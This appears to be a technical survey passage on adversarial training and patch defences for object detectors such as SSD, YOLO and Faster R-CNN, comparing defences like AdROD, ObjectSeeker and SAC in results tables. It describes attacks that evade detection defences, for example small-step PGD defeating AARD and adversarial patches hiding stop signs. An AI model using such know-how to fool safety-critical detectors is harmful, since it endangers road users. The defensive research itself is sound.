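For a detector, adversarial training means solving

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon}\ L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{box}} + L_{\text{obj}}\right]$$

where all three losses are for the altered image $x + \delta$. The inner step is an ordinary attack on the total loss, and the outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower that loss again. The objectness term applies only to detectors such as YOLOv4 that have an objectness score.

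A detector's class and box losses can conflict. If brightening a pixel by one level raises the class loss by 3 but lowers the box loss by 2, an attack on their sum brightens the pixel and makes the box more accurate. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, compared the gradients of the two losses on SSD and found that they differ in size and often in direction. Their multi-task method therefore makes two altered versions of each training image, one to raise the class loss and one to raise the box loss, and trains on whichever has the higher total loss.

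The table gives the mAP of SSD on PASCAL VOC, with a limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel:

| Training images | Clean | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | DAG | R-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Attacks on the class loss | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Attacks on the box loss | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Attacks on the sum | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
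| Multi-task method | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

The multi-task method did best against three of the four attacks, but it reduced accuracy on clean images by a third. Training against class attacks alone also protected well against box attacks, probably because both outputs share a backbone.

Different objects in an image can compete as well. In a photograph of a crowd with one dog, an attack on the total loss may concentrate on the people and leave the dog almost untouched, so the detector learns little about protecting dogs. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, give every class in the image equal weight:

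$$L = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\left(\ell_{\text{class},j} + \ell_{\text{box},j}\right)$$

$C$ is the number of classes in the image and $n_c$ is the number of anchors that match class $c$. If eight anchors match people and two match a dog, the dog gets half the total weight instead of a fifth. The method also caps each individual loss at 6 so that one badly predicted object can't dominate.

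On COCO, class weighting raised SSD's mAP under a ten-step class attack from 10.0 to 14.2. On PASCAL VOC it made no useful difference (22.4 with weighting and 22.9 without), which Chen and colleagues attribute to the small number of classes in most of its images. Accuracy on clean images was again much lower, with a COCO mAP of 23.7 compared with 45.1 after ordinary training.

Choi and Tian added objectness to the multi-task method for YOLOv4. They attack the class, box and objectness losses separately, choose the altered image with the highest total loss, and train on it together with the clean original. They also trained versions on only one kind of attack. The table gives mAP under a ten-step objectness attack with a limit of 4 levels:

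| Training | KITTI | COCO_traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 28.43 | 22.17 |
| Class and box attacks (multi-task method) | 36.13 | 33.26 |
| Objectness attacks only | 49.43 | 33.30 |
| Strongest of the three attacks | 42.26 | 34.77 |

Objectness training had a clear advantage on KITTI but almost none on COCO_traffic. Choi and Tian suggest that the class and box gradients conflict more on KITTI, so a detector benefits from ignoring both. They do not report the hardened detectors' accuracy on clean images, so any loss there is unknown. Objectness training also has no direct equivalent for CenterNet or YOLO26, which have no objectness score.

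### Testing the same defences with smaller steps

A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it is weak. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, re-tested three defences with 20 steps of PGD, each a quarter of the limit on how far a pixel may change. Earlier tests had used a step as large as the limit. If the limit and the step are both 8 levels, a pixel that starts at its original value can only change by −8, 0 or +8. Steps of 2 levels allow nine values, so the attack can adjust the perturbation more finely.

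The table gives AP at the 0.5 IoU threshold on PASCAL VOC, with a limit of 8 levels. The last three rows use a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet.

| Training | SSD, clean | SSD, class attack | Faster R-CNN, clean | Faster R-CNN, class attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.2 | 1.3 | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| AARD | 75.4 | 0.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Attacks on the total loss | 54.8 | 20.7 | 58.5 | 19.0 |
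| Multi-task | 55.3 | 19.6 | 60.0 | 18.2 |
| Class-weighted | 54.2 | 21.0 | 58.2 | 19.1 |
| Attacks on the total loss, robust backbone | 58.2 | 25.2 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Multi-task, robust backbone | 58.3 | 25.1 | 70.0 | 30.8 |
| Class-weighted, robust backbone | 57.4 | 27.7 | 69.0 | 32.2 |

AARD, a defence from 2022, uses an extra network to tell clean images from altered ones. Its developers reported an AP of 41.5 under this type of attack. When Li and colleagues tested the released code and weights under the same limit, changing only the step size, AP fell to 0.7, slightly below that of an undefended SSD. They found that the extra network recognised only large changes, so an attack made of small steps could evade it.

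Multi-task and class-weighted training still worked, but no better than attacking the total loss. The conflict between gradients, a serious handicap in Zhang and Wang's experiment, made little difference here. Changing the starting backbone helped far more than changing the training loss, especially for Faster R-CNN, whose AP under attack rose from about 19 to 32. Its clean accuracy also rose by about 11 points but remained well below that of the undefended detector.

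### How to keep a backbone robust

Earlier work on adversarial training for detectors started from the usual backbone, pretrained on clean ImageNet images, and used attacked images only when training the detector. Li and colleagues instead start from a publicly available backbone pretrained on attacked ImageNet images. Adversarial training needs a lot of data, and ImageNet is much larger than most detection datasets.

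The benefit depends on how carefully the detector's own training treats the backbone. These results are for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, with the same optimiser, AdamW, throughout:

| Starting backbone | Learning rate of the backbone | Clean AP | AP under class attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ImageNet, clean images | Full | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| From a detector trained on clean images | Full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
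| From ImageNet, attacked images | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| From ImageNet, attacked images | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| From ImageNet, attacked images | Zero | 64.5 | 30.0 |

At the full learning rate, the robust backbone lost nearly all of its advantage, presumably because training overwrote what it had learned. With the backbone's learning rate set to zero, only the rest of the detector was trained, yet AP under attack still reached 30.0. Most of the gain was therefore already in the backbone before detection training.

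Longer training can't easily replace a robust backbone. When Li and colleagues trained a detector with an ordinary backbone for ten times as long, its robustness levelled off well below that of the detector with a robust one. With the robust backbone, doubling the training time raised clean AP from 69.7 to 70.1 but lowered AP under attack from 32.2 to 31.2.

The method takes little more compute than ordinary detector training if a suitable backbone already exists. It uses "free" adversarial training, which computes the gradients for the weights and the pixels in the same pass through the network. Training repeats each batch of images four times and makes a quarter as many passes over the dataset to compensate. Full ten-step PGD training took many times longer and gave almost the same AP under attack (32.4, compared with 32.2 for the free method). Training a new robust backbone takes roughly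 three to four times as much compute as ordinary ImageNet training. None of this slows the finished detector, which is important for real-time use.

### Changing the head and changing the backbone

Li and colleagues then adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR (a relative of DETR that trains faster) and compared them on COCO with a limit of 4 levels. The combined attack raises the class and box losses together, with equal weight for each class.

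| Detector | Backbone and its ImageNet training | Clean AP | Class attack | Box attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50, clean images | 41.2 | 18.6 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50, clean images | 35.6 | 17.7 | 33.9 | 16.6 |
| DN-DETR | ResNet-50, clean images | 44.8 | 18.4 | 43.6 | 17.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50, attacked images | 49.3 | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
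| FCOS | ResNet-50, attacked images | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
| DN-DETR | ResNet-50, attacked images | 49.1 | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | ConvNeXt-T, attacked images | 55.4 | 32.4 | 46.4 | 35.9 |
| FCOS | ConvNeXt-T, attacked images | 53.8 | 31.7 | 50.8 | 30.4 |
| DN-DETR | ConvNeXt-T, attacked images | 52.0 | 32.0 | 47.4 | 30.9 |

Under the class attack, the three detectors with a robust ResNet-50 differ by at most 2.5 points of AP. Replacing that backbone with ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network with about as many weights, raises AP by 4.3 to 6.9 points. Li and colleagues conclude from results like these that the backbone matters more than the head.

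It is less clear from the other attacks that the backbone matters more than the head. Under the combined attack, the gap between Faster R-CNN and FCOS is 5.3 points with ResNet-50 and 5.5 with ConvNeXt-T, close to the average gain from changing the backbone. FCOS does best under the box attack and worst under the combined one, so the head does affect which kinds of attack a detector resists. But an attacker can choose the most damaging attack for each detector, and in that case the three heads differ by 3.4 points with ResNet-50 and 2.0 with ConvNeXt-T, while changing the backbone adds 3.5 to 6.9. The backbone therefore still matters more, though by a smaller margin than under the class attack.

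ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T differ in both structure and training. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues compared two ConvNeXt-T backbones with different adversarial training on ImageNet. One classified 44.4% of attacked ImageNet images correctly and the other 48.8%. The more robust backbone raised the AP of the three detectors under the class attack by 2.2 to 3.1 points. Better pre-training of the same network therefore had about as much effect as the largest difference between detection heads when all used ResNet-50.

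Zhang and Wang's earlier COCO results suggest instead that the choice of detector matters more than the backbone. With the same ResNet-50 backbone, SSD had an mAP of 16.4 under the R-AP attack, while RFB, a related one-stage detector, had 21.6. Across different backbones, SSD's mAP ranged only from 16.4 to 18.8. However, Zhang and Wang trained all their detectors from scratch, so none of them could benefit from a backbone that was already robust. RFB was also more accurate than SSD on clean images (24.7 against 18.0), which may explain most of its lead under attack. The backbone may matter more when earlier training has made it robust.

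A small experiment with an image classifier suggests why early layers matter. Li and colleagues split a ResNet-50 into two halves with about the same number of weights and applied adversarial training to only one. The network classified 38.56% of attacked images correctly when the early half was trained this way, but only 9.88% when the later half was. A small disturbance tends to grow as it passes through a network, so it is easier to suppress near the start. In a detector, the disturbance may already have grown in the backbone before it reaches the head.

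If the backbone matters more, designers should be able to gain robustness by shifting computation to it. Li and colleagues added three blocks to ConvNeXt-T and made the rest of each detector smaller. AP under the class attack rose slightly, by 0.9 points for Faster R-CNN, 1.6 for FCOS and 0.8 for DN-DETR. Clean AP also rose by about 1 point for each detector, and none became slower.

FCOS was the only one-stage detector in the COCO comparison, so the study can't show whether the same balance holds for YOLO or for CenterNet, which derives every detection from a single heatmap.

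### Training on a mixture of attacks

The methods above compute new attacks as the detector learns. Winter and colleagues instead trained YOLOv3 on a set of images altered in advance by published attacks, to find out which attacks make the best training material. They started from a detector trained on COCO and fine-tuned it on PASCAL VOC. The numbers after CAA and EBAD are the strengths of the attacks, and the table gives mAP:

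| Training images | Clean | CAA, 30 | EBAD, 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA, 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD, 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

OSFD, which disrupts the backbone's features, was the best single attack to train on, but detectors trained on it were still weak against strong mislabelling by EBAD. Using EBAD for a quarter of the training images largely removed this weakness, raising mAP against EBAD from 53.5 to 64.8, with almost no loss elsewhere. Mixing OSFD with CAA in the same proportions helped less, giving 58.4 against EBAD. Training on Phantom Sponges worked poorly, as one might expect, since it applies the same pattern to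 every image.

Adding clean images to the training set, so that only a quarter of the images carried the CAA attack, raised clean mAP by about 2 points but cut mAP against OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0. Some of the apparent robustness came from the detector being better suited to the test photographs rather than from training on attacks. Fine-tuning on clean PASCAL VOC images raised mAP against a weak version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7.

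These scores are much closer to clean accuracy than those of Li and colleagues, whose best Faster R-CNN still lost more than half its AP on PASCAL VOC. The gap probably comes from differences in the tests. Several of the hardened YOLOv3 detectors scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones. For example, the one trained on strong EBAD images scored 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 on weak EBAD images. An attack recomputed on the new weights should rarely improve a detector's accuracy, so the test images were probably made for the original detector. If so, the results are good evidence of protection against familiar or transferred attacks, but weak evidence of protection against an attacker who has the hardened detector's weights.

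### Finding or covering a patch

Training against small changes across the whole image may not protect a detector from patches. Many patch defences process the image before it reaches the detector. Segment and Complete (SAC), from 2022, uses a separate network to mark the pixels that seem to belong to a patch, fills out the marked area to a likely patch shape and removes it. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), from 2019, smooths areas where brightness changes sharply, as it does in many adversarial patterns. Neither method depends on how the detector produces boxes, but both rely on typical features of patches, so an attacker can try a smoother texture or an unusual shape.

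Certified defences are designed to work whatever a patch looks like. ObjectSeeker masks different parts of the image in turn and runs the detector on each version. If one mask covers the whole patch, the detector's output for that version can't depend on what the patch contains. If the detector still finds the object in that version, no pattern in that position can hide it. The guarantee applies only to patches up to a certain size and to objects that remain recognisable behind the mask. Patches on an object are harder to defend against because masking the patch also covers part of the object.

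DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defence, runs an image classifier with a small receptive field alongside the detector. It slides the classifier across the image and marks areas that seem to contain an object. A small patch can affect only a few of the classifier's local features, which makes it harder for the patch to erase a mark. If the classifier marks an object where the detector has no box, the system raises an alarm. It doesn't restore the missing box, so a car would still need a safe way to respond to the alarm.

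ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard work with any detector that outputs boxes, with or without anchors. By contrast, the gradient penalty that Saha and colleagues used against corner patches requires retraining the detector.

### AdROD's changing detectors

An attacker usually optimises a patch against fixed weights. *AdROD*, a paper from August 2026, presents a defence that changes the weights for every frame. A generator network turns random numbers into small changes to the detector:

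$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

$\Theta$ is a layer's original weight matrix, and $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as $\Theta$. For a 256 × 256 layer and matrices of width 4, the generator produces 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. For a small YOLO detector, this reduces the generator from 635 million weights to about 10 million.

AdROD creates ten detectors in this way and gives each one a differently scrambled image. The random numbers that change a detector's weights also determine how its image's pixels are reordered within 4 × 4 blocks. Through training on clean images, the generated detectors learn to handle their own scrambling. Both changes were needed for the strongest defence against an adversarial patch on stop signs. The attack success rate was 72.8% without a defence, 61.3% with changed weights alone, 49.8% when scrambling was the main source of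 variety, and 19.5% with both.

Accepting every box from ten detectors would produce many false ones, so the AdROD-I version keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. It also keeps less confident boxes if their objectness is among the ten that vary most between the detectors, because strong disagreement suggests that a patch is suppressing a real object in some detectors but not others. AdROD-I then adds the boxes that the original detector found in the unscrambled image.

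This step depends on the detector's design. A one-stage YOLO model has the same candidates at the same positions in every image, so AdROD can compare a candidate's objectness across all ten detectors. Faster R-CNN passes on different proposals each time, so AdROD takes objectness from the proposal stage and fills the gaps with low-scoring dummy boxes. CenterNet has fixed heatmap positions but no objectness. The spread of its heatmap scores might serve instead, but the experiments cover only YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

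AdROD-II saves computation by running the generated detectors only when an object it is tracking in a video vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames. This check works on the final boxes of any detector. It can fail if a patch hides an object from the moment it comes into view, because the object was never tracked. Neither version protects against attacks that create false objects.

### What patch defences cost

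The next table compares the defences on the small YOLO model. Clean mAP is for COCO, and times are relative to the undefended detector. The last three columns give the success rate of patches optimised against the undefended detector (lower is better).

| Defence | Clean mAP | Relative time | Stop signs | People, square patch | Cars, fixed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 1.0 | 72.8% | 58.7% | 91.3% |
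| LGS | 47.2 | 1.1 | 52.1% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| SAC | 55.8 | 5.6 | 72.8% | 12.4% | 64.4% |
| ObjectSeeker | 55.7 | 96.6 | 65.1% | 33.6% | 91.3% |
| Adversarial training on stop-sign patches | 53.9 | 1.0 | 19.0% | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| AdROD-I | 54.1 | 13.1 | 19.5% | 8.8% | 24.7% |

SAC worked well against square patches on people but did not change the success rate of any of the four stop-sign attacks, probably because it did not detect those patches. Adversarial training protected stop signs as well as AdROD did, without adding running time, but it made people slightly easier to hide from the detector.

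The differences in speed matter most for one-stage detectors because people often choose them for real-time video. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, the undefended YOLO model processed 66.9 frames per second. If ObjectSeeker were 96.6 times slower on that device too, each frame would take about 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 16 metres. AdROD-I processed 5.4 frames per second. AdROD-II ran at about the normal speed when there was no attack and averaged 13.9 frames per second during one.

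AdROD-II's delay in reacting can also matter at higher speeds. In a driving simulator, both versions prevented all missed stops at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-II occasionally missed the stop sign, while AdROD-I did not.

AdROD also worked on Faster R-CNN with a small MobileNetV3 backbone. With four generated detectors, the success rate of a printed stop-sign patch fell from 63.5% to 9.0% with AdROD-I and 7.1% with AdROD-II. Clean mAP fell from 25.2 to 22.2 with AdROD-I, a larger relative loss than on YOLO. The detector was inaccurate to begin with, so a more typical Faster R-CNN might behave differently.

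AdROD was less effective in a vehicle security test run by a third party, which used a wide-angle camera on a car travelling at 20 km/h. One patch succeeded in 75.9% of frames without a defence, 31.0% with AdROD-I and 34.5% with AdROD-II. In the researchers' own outdoor test of the YOLO model, the two versions reduced the average success rate to 2.5% and 5.8%, respectively.

*AdROD* also tests attackers who know how the defence works, including its generator, but not the random numbers in use. The strongest of these attacks raised the success rate against AdROD-I only from 19.5% to 25.7%, but it may have been poorly optimised. When the attacker trained a patch against ten generated detectors instead of two, its success against the undefended YOLO model fell from 62.1% to 22.2%. Such a patch is a weak test of the defence, and a better optimiser might find patches that work against both defended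 and undefended detectors. AARD also looked robust until it was attacked with smaller steps.
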